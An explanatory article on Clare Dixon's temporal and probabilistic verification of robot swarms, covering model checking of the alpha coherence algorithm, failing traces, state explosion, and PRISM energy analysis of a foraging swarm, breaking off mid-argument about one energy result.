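# Clare Dixon's temporal and probabilistic verification of robot swarms

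## Robot swarms and the idea of checking every possible run

A robot swarm is a group of simple, usually identical robots with no central controller. Each robot follows a few rules and reacts only to what it can detect nearby, while the designer wants a result from the whole group, such as staying together or bringing back more food than the robots use up in looking for it. Clare Dixon, a computer scientist who works on temporal logic (a formal language for statements about time), has used automated proof tools to check whether given rules for one robot lead to the behaviour the designer wants from the swarm. Her two main case studies, both from 2012, are the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep robots together, and a swarm that forages for food.

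Dixon is Professor of Computer Science at the University of Manchester, where she leads the Autonomy and Verification research group. Most of the swarm work dates from her years at the University of Liverpool, from 2001 to 2020. She worked there with Michael Fisher and Savas Konur, who is now a professor at the University of Bradford. Their collaborator Alan Winfield, of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, had designed swarms with his colleagues and watched them run.

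### Why one robot's rules do not settle what the swarm does

Engineers want to use robot swarms in places that are dangerous for people, such as deep water, contaminated sites and space. As Dixon, Winfield and colleagues explain in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012), many cheap robots can replace one or two expensive ones, and losing a few need not end the mission. But the designer gives up direct control over what the group does. Swarm behaviour that arises from the robots' interactions, and isn't written into any single robot's program, is called emergent behaviour.

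Schupp, Leofante and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems*, describe a small example in which each robot has a clock that climbs steadily to a threshold. On reaching it, the robot flashes a light and resets its clock to zero. Whenever one robot flashes, every other robot multiplies its own clock reading by a fixed factor greater than one, or resets to zero if the result would reach the threshold. The robots end up flashing in unison, although no rule requires this. A single robot's behavior is easy to follow, but seeing that the whole group will flash together requires reasoning about how the clocks affect one another from many different starting positions.

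Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, report that researchers have not agreed on a definition of either "emergence" or "swarm". Engineers, for example, tend to accept a drone light show as a swarm, while biologists and psychologists tend not to. They also describe a view that ties emergence to surprise, in which the only way to learn what a system will do is to run it. A weaker definition is enough for Dixon's work, in which emergent behaviour is behaviour that comes out of the interactions. Such behaviour is predictable in principle if someone can follow all the consequences of the rules, but this remains hard in practice. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, still call getting from local rules to group behaviour a central challenge of the field.

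### Sampling runs and covering all of them

Roboticists usually study a swarm by experimenting with real robots or by simulating them, and both methods check only a sample of the possible runs. If two robots each choose left or right at ten separate moments, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations of choices, a little over a million. A thousand simulations cover less than a tenth of one per cent of them, and may miss a fault that needs one particular sequence of turns. Dixon pointed to this limitation in *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms* (2015), saying that errors found in trials are relevant only to the scenarios that somebody constructed. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues including Dixon, extends the point to autonomous robots in general and concludes that testing and simulation alone cannot ensure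 that they behave correctly.

Model checking is an automatic method that tests a property against every possible run of a finite model. The user supplies the model and the property. The model lists states, each a complete snapshot of all the robots, and the states that can follow each one. The property is a formula in temporal logic. The program returns "true" if every run from every starting state satisfies the property. Otherwise, it returns a failing trace, which is a run that breaks the property, written out state by state.

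The method works only on a finite model, but a real robot can stand at infinitely many points and face in infinitely many directions. The user therefore first needs an abstraction, a simplified version of the system that might, for example, replace continuous space with a grid. The robot's rules are easier to model because engineers often design a simple robot's controller as a finite-state machine, with a handful of modes and conditions for switching between them. Schupp and colleagues object that continuous motion may be what produces an emergent behaviour, in which case a grid leaves out the cause. The check still covers every possible run of the model, but their objection limits what anyone can conclude from the result about physical robots.

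Dixon and colleagues therefore treat each answer as one step in a repeated process. If the answer is "true", they make the abstraction more realistic and check again. If they get a failing trace, they read it by hand and ask what the real robots would do in that situation. Sometimes the rules need revising, but in other cases they would cope, and the trace exists only because the abstraction allows something that could not happen on the laboratory floor.

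### Statements about time

The temporal logic in this work treats a run as an endless sequence of states, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, one for each moment. To ordinary logic ("not", "and", "or") it adds operators that look along the sequence. For any statement A, at moment i:

- ○A, "next A", is true if A is true at moment i + 1.
- ◇A, "sometime A", is true if A is true at moment i or at some later moment.
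- □A, "always A", is true if A is true at moment i and at every later moment.

The operators can be combined, and their order matters. For two robots, C stands for a moment when they are within range of each other and D for a moment when they are not. The table gives four runs, each of which continues for ever in the pattern of its last entries.

| Run | □ connected (always) | ◇ connected (eventually) | □◇ connected (infinitely often) | ◇□ connected (from some moment on, always) |
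|---|---|---|---|---|
| C C C C C C … | true | true | true | true |
| D D C C C C … | false | true | true | true |
| C D C D C D … | false | true | true | false |
| D C D D D D … | false | true | false | false |

"Eventually connected" is too weak a requirement for a swarm, because it is true even in the last run, where the robots meet once and then lose each other for good. "Always connected" is too strong for robots that may drift out of range and come back. "Always sometime connected" is between the two and requires that at every moment there is still a connection to come, so no separation is permanent. But it doesn't limit how long a separation can last, so two robots that met once every million steps would satisfy it.

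Watching the robots cannot settle a property of this last kind, because two robots that have been apart for an hour may still meet, and two that have just met may never meet again. A model checker can settle it because its model has finitely many states, so an endless run must return to a state it has already visited. To refute "always sometime connected", the program looks for a reachable loop in which the robots are disconnected at every state. The failing trace is finite, consisting of a path into the loop and one trip round it. If the model contains no such loop, the property holds on all runs, including endless ones.

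### Putting probabilities on the steps

A model of this sort records what can happen next but not how likely it is. Knowing only what can happen is often uninformative when a robot is searching for food or a radio link sometimes fails. A Markov chain gives each possible next state a probability that depends only on the present state.

Take a chain with just two states, connected and disconnected. A connected robot stays connected at the next step with probability 0.9 and loses contact with probability 0.1. A disconnected robot regains contact with probability 0.5 and stays disconnected with probability 0.5. PRISM, the program that Konur, Dixon and Fisher used for the foraging swarm, is a probabilistic model checker: it takes a model with probabilities and returns how likely a property is to hold. A query to it looks like this:

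P=? [ F<=3 "connected" ]

According to PRISM's manual page *The P operator*, "P=?" is a query for a probability, and F means "sometime". Here F has a limit of three steps. A robot that starts out disconnected fails to regain contact within three steps only if it stays disconnected three times in a row, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the answer is 0.875. This answer is calculated from the numbers in the model, not estimated from simulated runs, so it has no sampling error, but its accuracy depends on the 0.9 and 0.5 chosen for the model.

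For the same chain, "always sometime connected" is false if the probabilities are ignored, because one possible run stays in the disconnected state for ever. When the probabilities are included, that run has probability zero, and the robot is connected infinitely often with probability one. Whether this difference matters depends on whether the designer trusts the 0.5 probability.

### State explosion

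A state of the model is a snapshot of all the robots together, so the number of states multiplies with every robot added. If one robot can be in 100 states, two robots have 10,000 possible combinations, three have a million, and ten have 10²⁰. This exponential growth is called state explosion. A more faithful abstraction makes it worse. For example, a finer grid that doubles the number of states per robot multiplies the total for ten robots by 1,024.

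Although the rules of a swarm are short, the model of a swarm is enormous. Dixon (2020), in *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, asked how anyone can know that a result still holds for n + 1 robots if the computer can manage only n. Recording how many robots are in each state, rather than which ones, makes the model somewhat smaller, but this works only if the property does not depend on the identity of particular robots. The problem is most serious for behaviours that require a minimum number of robots. Swarm taxis, in which a group moves towards a beacon, typically takes at least five robots, according to Dixon and colleagues, so a check limited to two or three would never detect it.

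### The 2005 specification

The collaboration first attempted this in 2005, when Winfield and Jin Sa at the University of the West of England worked with Mari-Carmen Fernández-Gago, Dixon and Fisher at Liverpool. In *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, they argued that few real applications would tolerate a swarm that only possibly did its job, so designers would need to prove that the desired behaviour emerges. An earlier NASA project on swarms of small spacecraft had compared four formalisms and found none sufficient on its own. Other researchers had applied model checking to a team of robots, but that team had a central supervisor and so avoided the difficulty of verifying a swarm, which has no central control.

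Winfield and colleagues proposed four steps: specify the individual robot, combine the robots into a specification of the swarm, specify the desired emergent behaviour, and prove that the swarm specification implies that behaviour. Their example was a swarm running a simplified version of the alpha algorithm, in which robots stay together using only radio, without knowing their own positions. The robots move on a grid and face north, south, east or west. The simplified version leaves out collision avoidance and sets the neighbour threshold α to one, so a robot counts as connected if it detects at least one other robot. A connected robot keeps moving forward. A robot that loses contact turns round and heads back, and when it regains contact it makes a random quarter turn and continues forward.

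For each robot they wrote a safety formula for the moves it is allowed to make and a liveness formula for the moves it must make in each situation. They wanted both because a robot that only avoids forbidden moves might do nothing. Under one clause of the liveness formula, if robot i is acting, is in forward mode and is not connected, it turns 180 degrees, moves one step, and at the next moment is in coherence mode, the mode for returning to the swarm. They represented the swarm as the conjunction of all the robots' formulas, plus a condition that only one robot acts at a time, in any order.

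They then wrote down two emergent behaviours:

- Property 1: □◇ (every robot is connected to at least one other).
- Property 2: ◇□ (every robot is connected to at least k others), for a k fixed in advance.

In property 1 the words "every robot" are inside the temporal operators, so the formula requires moments when all the robots are connected at once, not just a time for each robot separately. Even so, neither formula quite captures "the swarm stays together", so proving either one would have established less than the designer wanted. Four robots that split into two pairs and drive apart for ever satisfy property 1, as long as each pair stays connected. The authors pointed out the same gap in property 2, which allows the swarm to break up into separate groups of k + 1 robots, and added that this can happen under the alpha algorithm.

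Once the swarm and the property are both formulas, the designer's hope becomes a precise conjecture, "Swarm ⇒ property 1". The conjecture still has to be proved, because rules that scatter the robots can be written as formulas just as easily. The group experimented with TeMP, an automatic theorem prover for a restricted form of temporal logic in which any part of a formula that begins with a temporal operator may contain at most one free variable. To fit the swarm into that form, they limited it to a finite number of robots on a finite grid. They reported that the prover could carry out such proofs, but that the translation produced many clauses and the proofs took a long time. They published no finished proof of either property. An earlier conference version by the same five authors, *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, had called the project a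 work in progress. The group also remarked in passing that a model checker could be used instead on a swarm limited to finite size.

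## Checking whether robots running the alpha algorithm stay together

The alpha algorithm belongs to a family of methods that Nembrini (2005), in *Minimalist Coherent Swarming of Wireless Networked Autonomous Mobile Robots*, developed for keeping robots together with only a short-range radio and a collision sensor. A robot cannot tell in which direction its neighbours lie. The 2005 specification used a simplified version of the algorithm, and the full rules are:

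- Drive forward by default.
- At regular intervals, exchange radio messages with any robots in range and count them. These are the robot's neighbours.
- If the count falls below the neighbour threshold α, turn 180 degrees and drive back.
- When the count recovers, turn in a random direction and drive on. Without this rule the swarm would collapse in on itself.
- If the collision sensor detects something close by, steer away from it.

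Nembrini and Winfield, in *Emergent Swarm Morphology Control of Wireless Networked Mobile Robots*, compare two robots following these rules to a pair joined by elastic. When the robots drift out of range, both turn round and meet again. Both must turn because all the robots drive at the same speed, and if only one turns back, the result can be what Nembrini and Winfield call "an endless pursuit".

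With more robots, they found that reacting to every lost connection makes the swarm clump together. The threshold α prevents this by letting a robot ignore a lost connection as long as it still has enough others. But then one robot may turn back while the robot it has lost drives on.

### The model

The 2005 specification did not include a finished proof. Dixon, Winfield and Fisher (2011) turned to model checking and published preliminary results, which Dixon and colleagues extended in the 2012 paper. They used NuSMV, an open-source model checker.

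As in 2005, the robots move on a grid in four directions, and α starts at 1. The grid wraps round, so a robot leaving by the top edge reappears at the bottom. Each square holds at most one robot, and a robot moves one square per step. Its wireless range is initially one square, so it is connected if another robot is in any of the eight squares around it. All the robots start connected, facing in any direction.

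Each robot is in forward mode or coherence mode, and its next move depends on its mode and on whether it is connected:

| Mode | Connected | Not connected |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | move forward | turn 180°, move, switch to coherence |
| Coherence | turn 90° left or right, move, switch to forward | move forward |

If the square ahead is occupied, the robot sidesteps, or backs up if both sides are occupied too, and keeps facing the same way.

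On a 5 × 5 grid, one robot has 25 possible squares, four directions and two modes, which gives 200 possible states. Connection needs no variable because the program can work it out from the positions. For r robots on an n × n grid the total is (n × n × 4 × 2)^r, which is 40,000 for two robots on the 5 × 5 grid and 8,000,000 for three. Three robots on an 8 × 8 grid already have about 134 million states, and in some versions the model must also record whose turn it is, which raises the total to 2.8 billion.

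The property is □◇(robot i is connected) for every robot i, which means that every robot is connected infinitely often. This is weaker than the first property in the 2005 specification, which required moments when all the robots were connected at once. A swarm that has split up can satisfy either property, and for this reason Dixon acknowledged in 2015 that the weaker one "isn't exactly what we need". This matters little with two or three robots, because a permanent split leaves at least one robot alone, which violates the property. It also matters only when the answer is "true", because a swarm that fails even this weak requirement certainly does not stay together.

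### Four ways of letting the robots move

The model also has to specify the order in which the robots act. Dixon and colleagues tried four options, testing each with two robots on grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 and with three robots on 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 grids.

| Option | Who moves when | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair asynchrony | any robot, any number of times in a row, but each moves infinitely often | false | false |
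| Non-strict turn taking | one at a time, each once per round, in any order | false | false |
| Strict turn taking | one at a time, always in the same order | false | false |
| Synchrony | all at the same moment | true | false |

Dixon and her colleagues had expected fair asynchrony to be the most realistic choice, since real robots share no clock and their motors differ slightly. After seeing the failures, they concluded that synchrony was the best of the four choices. Fair asynchrony allows one robot to take hundreds of steps while another stands still, which real robots never do. Under turn taking, a robot that has lost contact must wait for others to move before it can react. Real robots move at almost the same speed and check their connections several times per movement step, so two robots that lose each other react at almost the same time. The synchronous two-robot runs also looked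 like the real robots' movements.

Choosing an assumption after seeing which one gives "true" could bias the result, so the reasons for the choice need checking against the robots. In *Modelling a Wireless Connected Swarm of Mobile Robots*, Winfield, Liu and colleagues simulated the Bristol robots with a speed of 0.15 metres per second, a wireless range of 2 metres and a connection check every 3 seconds. If one grid square stands for 2 metres, a robot makes about four checks while crossing it, which agrees with the claim of several checks per step. Two robots whose checks are out of phase may react up to 3 seconds apart, and in that time a robot covers 45 centimetres, less than a quarter of a square. Synchrony, which treats this delay as zero, is therefore closer to the robots' behaviour than turn taking, which stretches the delay between two robots to the time it takes to cross a whole square.

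Synchrony is still an idealisation, and the two-robot success depends on it. Leaving collision avoidance aside, two robots always lose contact at the same moment. If both then turn and step back at once, they return to the squares they have just left, where they were in contact, so no separation lasts longer than one step. In their own simulations, Nembrini and Winfield had shuffled the order of updates and altered the robots' clocks at random so that the robots would not fall into step by accident. Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015), in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, rejected synchrony because it lets two robots facing each other swap squares, which solid robots cannot do.

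The failure under strict turn taking may come from making the wireless range as short as a single step, rather than from turn taking itself. In the failing trace, two robots are heading north in neighbouring columns, one row apart. The robot in front moves first, which opens a gap of two rows and breaks contact. The robot behind would have closed the gap by carrying on, but on its turn it finds no neighbour and turns south. The front robot then turns south as well, and the two move south for ever, two rows apart. With a wireless range of two squares, the first move would not have broken contact. Dixon noted in 2015 that the alpha algorithm is meant to have a step shorter than the avoidance range, and an avoidance range shorter than the wireless range. In the first set of checks all three were one square, and the 2012 paper reports results for a longer wireless range only under synchrony.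 Antuña and colleagues wrote their own version of the algorithm with strict turn taking and got "true" for two robots on a 5 × 5 grid, where the 2012 model gives "false". They left open which version, if either, is wrong.

Whether the property holds for two robots therefore depends on modelling choices that nobody has settled. The property failed for three robots under all four options, so that result is more reliable.

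### The robot that never catches up

The table shows the failing trace that NuSMV returned for three synchronous robots on a 5 × 5 grid, with a wireless range of one square and α = 1. Each pair gives the column and then the row, with rows numbered from south to north.

| State | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) north | (0,1) north | (1,0) south, connected |
| 2 | (0,1) north | (0,2) north | (1,4) south, not connected |
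| 3 | (0,2) north | (0,3) north | (1,0) north, not connected |
| 4 | (0,3) north | (0,4) north | (1,1) north, not connected |
| 5 | (0,4) north | (0,0) north | (1,2) north, not connected |
| 6 | (0,0) north | (0,1) north | (1,3) north, not connected |
| 7 | (0,1) north | (0,2) north | (1,4) north, not connected |
| 8 | (0,2) north | (0,3) north | (1,0) north, not connected |

At the start, all three robots are within range of one another. Robots 1 and 2 move north while robot 3 moves south, off the bottom edge and onto the top row. Robot 3 is now out of range of both the others, so it turns round and steps back to where it began. By then robot 1 is two rows north of it and robot 2 is three rows north. Robots 1 and 2 are still within range of each other, which satisfies α = 1, so neither turns back. All three then move north at the same speed, so robot 3 stays two rows behind robot 1. State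 8 is identical to state 3, so the loop repeats for ever.

No robot makes a random turn in this run, because a robot does so only when it regains contact while in coherence mode, and robot 3 never does. The failure therefore does not depend on an endless series of unlucky random choices, which would have probability zero in a probabilistic model. Antuña and colleagues attribute the three-robot failure in their own checks to random choices that can repeat forever without restoring contact, but that explanation does not fit this trace.

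Dixon and colleagues then varied the wireless range and α while keeping the robots synchronous. With a wireless range of two squares, two robots still succeeded on grids up to 10 × 10, and three still failed on every grid tried, from 6 × 6 to 8 × 8. In the trace they printed, one robot makes a single random turn, and then all three drive south, two of them connected and the third disconnected. Raising only α to 2, so that each of the three robots needs both others in range, did not help. All three robots then react to a lost connection, but they eventually drive north in coherence mode, two of them side by side or in line and the third out of range. None of them turns, because none has two neighbours. Setting both the wireless range and α to 2 also produced a failing trace, on an 8 × 8 grid.

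The designers already knew of a flaw that fits this pattern. Nembrini and Winfield describe swarms in which a robot or group is connected to the rest by a single link, which graph theory calls a bridge. If that link breaks, the robots at its ends may have enough other neighbours to ignore the loss. A related weak point is a cut-vertex, a single robot whose removal would split the network. The 2012 paper treats the two together and attributes its three-robot failures to this known problem.

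The trace above matches the name only loosely. Robot 3 starts connected to both other robots, and the network contains neither a bridge nor a cut-vertex. Robot 3 loses both connections in one step because robots driving in opposite directions move two squares further apart per step, and the wireless range is only one square. If the robots moved smoothly, robot 3 would lose robot 2 first and briefly stay connected only to robot 1. The coarse grid skips that moment, but in both cases the failure happens because robots 1 and 2 have enough neighbours not to react.

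Nembrini's beta algorithm deals with this by having robots exchange lists of their neighbours. When a robot loses a neighbour, it checks how many of its remaining neighbours can still detect the lost robot, and turns back if there are too few. In the smooth version of the run, robot 1 would find that robot 2 had also lost robot 3, and turn back.

To check whether the failures came only from the NuSMV model, Dixon and colleagues wrote a separate simulation in NetLogo, a program for modelling many interacting agents. They based it on Nembrini's pseudocode and did not restrict it to a small grid. When they entered the starting positions and settings from the synchronous failing traces, they saw runs of the same form each time, so a programming error or the small grid is unlikely to explain the failures. But the simulated robots were also idealised, so the agreement is weaker evidence about physical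 robots.

### Larger grids

A trace on a 5 × 5 grid might exist only because the grid is so small. A property might also hold only because the grid is small, since robots that have lost each other may meet again on the far side if the grid wraps round. Antuña and colleagues found that, for three robots, the property was true on 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 grids but false on 5 × 5. On a 3 × 3 grid, robots with a range of one square cannot lose contact.

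Dixon and colleagues addressed part of this problem by proving that, for synchronous robots, a grid-independent failing trace on an n × n grid can be extended to any larger m × m grid. A trace is grid independent if the same moves on an infinite grid give every robot the same connections at every moment. The proof unrolls the trace onto the infinite grid, then wraps it up again at the larger size. A robot at (x, y) on the small grid is at (jn + x, kn + y) on the infinite one, where j and k count how many times it has gone round the small grid in each direction.

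The theorem requires 2α + 1 < n, and its proof treats two robots as connected when their columns and rows each differ by at most α. Here α must mean the wireless range, not the neighbour threshold. A robot with range w can detect others in a square 2w + 1 cells wide, and the condition ensures that this square doesn't cover the grid. The slip doesn't matter in the first experiments, where the range and the threshold are both 1. But if α is read as the threshold, the condition would exclude the 5 × 5 grid on which the failure with a threshold of 2 occurred.

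The proof is also incomplete. It shows that robots in contact on the small grid are in contact on the larger one, but for a failure to carry over, robots out of contact on the small grid must also be out of contact on the larger one. This doesn't follow automatically, since robots seven rows apart on the infinite grid are two rows apart on a 5 × 5 grid and in the same row on a 7 × 7 grid. The missing step is easy to fill in for the three-robot trace. On any m × m grid with m of at least 5, robot 3 stays two rows behind robot 1 and, measured the other way round the grid, m − 3 rows ahead of robot 2. Both distances exceed the range of one square, so this failure occurs on every larger grid.

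The theorem does not show that a property verified on one grid also holds on larger grids. A property is true only if it holds on every run, and a larger grid allows runs that a smaller one does not. The property verified for two robots probably does hold on larger grids, but the support for this comes from the argument about both robots stepping back at once.

Antuña and colleagues made it possible to check larger grids directly. Shifting or rotating the whole swarm does not affect the algorithm, but the 2012 model counts each shifted or rotated arrangement as a separate state. They used a form of symmetry reduction, fixing one robot at square (0,0) facing north and describing the others relative to it. For three robots, the largest grid they could check grew from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16, and the time for a 6 × 6 grid fell from almost ten hours to seven minutes. The method helped less with adding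 robots, because it removes only one robot's position and direction from the state count, and each additional robot still multiplies the total. A full check of four robots did not finish within the five-day limit, although a check with restricted starting positions did find a failing trace.

### Larger swarms

Two or three robots are hardly a swarm, and simulation studies of the alpha algorithm typically used 40 robots and thresholds of 5, 10 or 15. A failure with three robots and α = 1 might therefore be weak evidence about how those larger swarms behave. Dixon and colleagues replied that very small groups test the lower limit of swarm size and demand more of the algorithm than large swarms with high thresholds do. That is a good reason to use small groups to find faults, but it also implies that a larger swarm might stay together where three robots fail to.

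However, larger swarms do not necessarily stay connected more often. In simulations by Nembrini and Winfield, the swarm was still connected at the end of 85% of runs with 20 robots, but only 66% of runs with 60. They explain that a bridge or cut-vertex is more likely to form in a larger network.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, tried to cover all swarm sizes by finding a cutoff, a size whose result for a property also holds for every larger swarm. Their method follows one robot in full and replaces the others with a single abstract agent, which records only which states are occupied by at least one of them. If the property holds in this abstract model, it holds for every number of robots. It did not hold for the alpha algorithm, but this did not prove that it fails in an actual swarm, because the abstract model may allow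 runs that no number of robots could produce. The program therefore searched for a swarm size at which actual robots could reproduce the relevant behaviour of the abstract model, and found that three were enough.

The property was false for one robot, true for two and false for three, which was the cutoff. It therefore fails for every swarm of three or more in their model, a synchronous 5 × 5 grid with a wireless range of one square. Finding the cutoff took about nine minutes and checking three robots took about 15 seconds, while a direct check of seven robots ran out of time.

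In the failing run, all three robots start in the same square, which is possible because the model has no collision avoidance. Two go east and one goes west. The westbound robot loses contact, turns round and follows the pair forever, two squares behind. Adding any number of robots to the eastbound pair doesn't change the outcome, so the run is easy to extend by hand to larger swarms.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio state that they set α to 2, but their results fit a threshold of one neighbour. In the failing run, the two eastbound robots count as connected although each has only the other in range. They also report "true" for a swarm of two, which could never be connected if each robot needed two neighbours.

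The result covers any number of robots, but only with the threshold fixed at its lowest useful value, so it does not apply to 40 robots with α = 10. The model also leaves out collision avoidance, which matters because a 5 × 5 grid with one robot per square holds only 25. A result of "false" does not mean that failure is likely. If every robot picks one of four directions with equal chance, one robot starts in one direction and all the others in the opposite direction in 12 of 64 cases for three robots, but in only 40 of about a million for ten. Other runs may fail as well, so these figures are not the overall chance of failure.

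A cutoff of this kind also exists only for some swarms, because the method requires swarms of different sizes to behave essentially alike. Many group behaviours appear only when there are enough robots. In a second paper that year, *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore replaced the cutoff with an emergence threshold, a number of robots at or above which a given property always holds, even if it fails in smaller swarms. Their procedure finds a threshold whenever one exists, and they demonstrated it on the beta algorithm.

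## Calculating the energy and activity of a foraging swarm with PRISM

In a foraging swarm, robots leave a shared nest, search an arena for food, carry what they find back to the nest, and rest before going out again. Each item of food adds energy to the swarm, while searching uses energy. Whether the swarm gains energy overall depends on how often its robots find food. Dixon and Fisher began with a model that records only what can happen, not how likely it is, so it could not be used to determine this.

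### Proving that food reaches the nest

Behdenna, Dixon and Fisher (2009) used theorem provers instead of a model checker in *Deductive verification of simple foraging robotic behaviours*. As in 2005, they wrote the robot's rules and the desired property as temporal formulas. A prover adds the negation of the property to the rules and tries to derive a contradiction, which would prove the property.

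Dixon and her colleagues gave each robot nine phases, including resting, walking at random, scanning the arena and carrying food home. They replaced the robot's clocks with plain statements such as "the searching time is over". For one robot, a prover called TRP++ took less than a tenth of a second to prove that the robot deposits food infinitely often.

However, this proof depends on strong assumptions. The robot's rules alone allow it to search until its time runs out, go home with nothing, and repeat this forever. Behdenna and colleagues therefore assumed that a robot walking at random eventually finds food in time, that a robot moving towards food eventually grabs it, and that a robot carrying food home eventually deposits it. The property follows almost immediately from these assumptions. The researchers defended the assumptions about finding and grabbing food as a substitute for probability,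 since a robot that has some chance of success and keeps trying will eventually succeed. They found that without those two assumptions, a robot could return to the nest infinitely often and never bring any food.

They got a less obvious result by modelling each item of food separately. If there are one robot and two items, and the items reappear in the arena only after both have reached the nest, the robot grabs each item infinitely often. If each item instead reappears as soon as the robot delivers it, the robot may fetch the same one for ever.

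State explosion soon limited this approach too. With two robots and three items, TRP++ took more than three minutes to prove that the robots grab a given item infinitely often, and it failed to prove this for all three items together within ten minutes.

To cover swarms of any size, Behdenna and colleagues used first-order temporal logic, in which a variable can stand for any robot. When the formulas did not mention particular food items, another prover, TSPASS, showed in under a second that every robot in a swarm of any size deposits food infinitely often. Particular items were harder to include because the statement "robot Y will still be holding item X at the next moment" has two free variables, and the prover's logic allows only one after a temporal operator, as in the 2005 work. They had to write out each item separately, which limited the number of items but not the number of robots.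 With just two items, TSPASS quickly refuted statements that contradicted the rules, but within ten minutes it could not confirm any that were consistent with them. Confirming that a statement is possible takes longer because the prover must exhaust the whole search instead of stopping at the first contradiction.

None of these proofs establishes how long a robot takes to find food or how much energy it uses searching, and Behdenna and colleagues named probabilistic logic as a next step.

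### One robot with probabilities and time limits

Konur, Dixon and Fisher (2010), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, took that step with PRISM. They adapted a robot that Liu, Winfield and Sa had modelled in 2007, which has five states:

| State | What may happen at each step | When the time limit runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | finds food with probability γf and starts grabbing; otherwise keeps searching | after Ts steps, starts homing |
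| Grabbing | picks up the food with probability γg and starts depositing; loses sight of it with probability γl and searches again; otherwise keeps trying | after Tg steps, starts homing |
| Depositing | carries food to the nest | after Td steps, rests |
| Homing | returns to the nest without food | after Th steps, rests |
| Resting | stays in the nest | after Tr steps, searches |

All the robots start in the searching state. In the main experiments, each step lasts one second, every time limit is 50 seconds, γg is 0.8 and γl is 0.1. The food probability γf varies, because it represents how much food is in the arena.

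Liu and colleagues' robots also steered around each other, but Konur and colleagues left this out of their model. Dixon later suggested restoring it by adding an avoidance state for each state except resting.

### Counting robots instead of tracking them

Even without the timers, 100 robots with five states each have 5¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. PRISM can handle models with around 10¹⁰ states. Konur and colleagues therefore used counting abstraction, which records only how many robots are in each state. There are only 4,598,126 ways to divide 100 identical robots among five states, and the abstraction loses no information needed to check properties of the swarm as a whole.

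Including the timers would undo most of the reduction in the model's size. If the model also recorded how many of its 50 seconds each robot had spent in its current state, it would need 250 categories instead of five, and there would be about 10⁸⁹ ways to divide the robots among them.

Konur and colleagues then removed chance from the movement between states. They used difference equations to calculate the number of robots in each state at the next step from the current numbers and the probabilities. If 20 robots are searching and γf is 0.3, six always start grabbing and the other 14 keep searching. The model rounds fractional results to the nearest whole robot. A given swarm size and food probability therefore produce a single run, which passes through only about 10,000 states in 10,000 seconds.

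### The energy equation

The swarm's energy E changes at each step according to

E(t + 1) = E(t) + Ed·D − Es·S − Eg·G − Eh·H − Er·R

Here S, G, H and R are the numbers of robots searching, grabbing, homing and resting at time t, and D is the number that have just deposited food. Konur and colleagues set the energy a robot uses per step at 50 units for searching or grabbing, 4 for homing and 2 for resting. Each food item adds 250 units, which is the amount left after they subtracted the energy used to carry it home.

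Suppose that 60 of 100 robots are searching, 10 are grabbing, 10 are homing, 10 are resting and 10 have just completed a deposit. The deposits bring in 10 × 250 = 2,500 units. The other robots use 3,000 + 500 + 40 + 20 = 3,560 units, so the swarm's energy falls by 1,060 in that step.

In simulations with 100 robots, the swarm lost energy over time when γf was below 0.5 and gained energy when it was above. A rough calculation for one robot's trip gives the same break-even point. At γf = 0.5, the robot searches for two steps on average, which uses 100 units of energy. It uses another 50 in one step of grabbing and 100 in 50 steps of resting, for a total of 250 units, the same amount the food provides. This calculation ignores failed grabs, which raise the average energy use to 275 units and the break-even point to about 0.64, so the simulations match the published values only roughly.

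### What the reported probabilities range over

Konur and colleagues then used PRISM to check properties over ranges of settings. The swarm started with 2,000,000 units of energy.

| Property | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From t = 2,000 to t = 10,000, energy is never below its starting level | 100 to 500 robots; constant γf between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Energy is always above 1,900,000 | 100 to 500 robots; γf starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 every 1,000 seconds | holds with probability 1 |
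| Energy passes 3,000,000 and is above it at t = 10,000 | 100 to 500 robots; γf falls in the same way | 0.31 |
| After t = 2,000, at least 10 robots are searching | 100 to 200 robots; a variable resting time | 0.99 |

The figure of 0.59 appears to be the share of parameter settings for which the swarm's energy stays at or above its starting level, not the chance of this happening at a particular setting. Once the swarm size and γf are fixed, the equations as described are deterministic, so the probability for any one setting would be 0 or 1. An intermediate figure makes sense only if the calculation also treats the settings as random. If every whole-number swarm size and every value of γf counts equally, there are 401 × 101 = 40,501 settings, and about 23,900 of them would meet the condition.

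Konur and colleagues did not explain in 2010 how they weighted the settings, so this is an interpretation, but the simulations give it some support. If the outcome depended only on whether γf was at least 0.5, about half the settings would succeed, which is not far from 0.59. On this reading, the figure depends on the range of settings chosen, and checking only values of γf above 0.7 would raise it without any change to the robots. A designer who knows how much food there is would learn more from the result for that value.

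The figure of 0.31 has a similar meaning. Konur and colleagues describe it as the probability that, if the energy passes 3,000,000, it also ends above that level. But their formula requires both, so a swarm that never reaches 3,000,000 counts as a failure. Since γf follows a fixed schedule here, only the swarm size varies, and 0.31 would correspond to about 124 of the 401 sizes. Small swarms may fail because they never collect enough food to reach that level.

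The result with probability 1 should be the strongest of the four, because it claims that no setting fails. However, it is hard to reconcile with the published energy values:

- **While food is plentiful:** a successful trip costs at least 200 units and takes at least 102 seconds, so it gains at most 50. In the first 5,000 seconds, 500 robots could therefore gain at most about 1.2 million units. After that, γf is 0.5 or lower and the swarm no longer gains energy.
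- **When food is scarce:** in the last 1,000 seconds γf is only 0.1, so an average search takes ten steps and costs 500 units. Each trip then loses about 400 units, and 500 robots making nine trips each would lose about 1.8 million.

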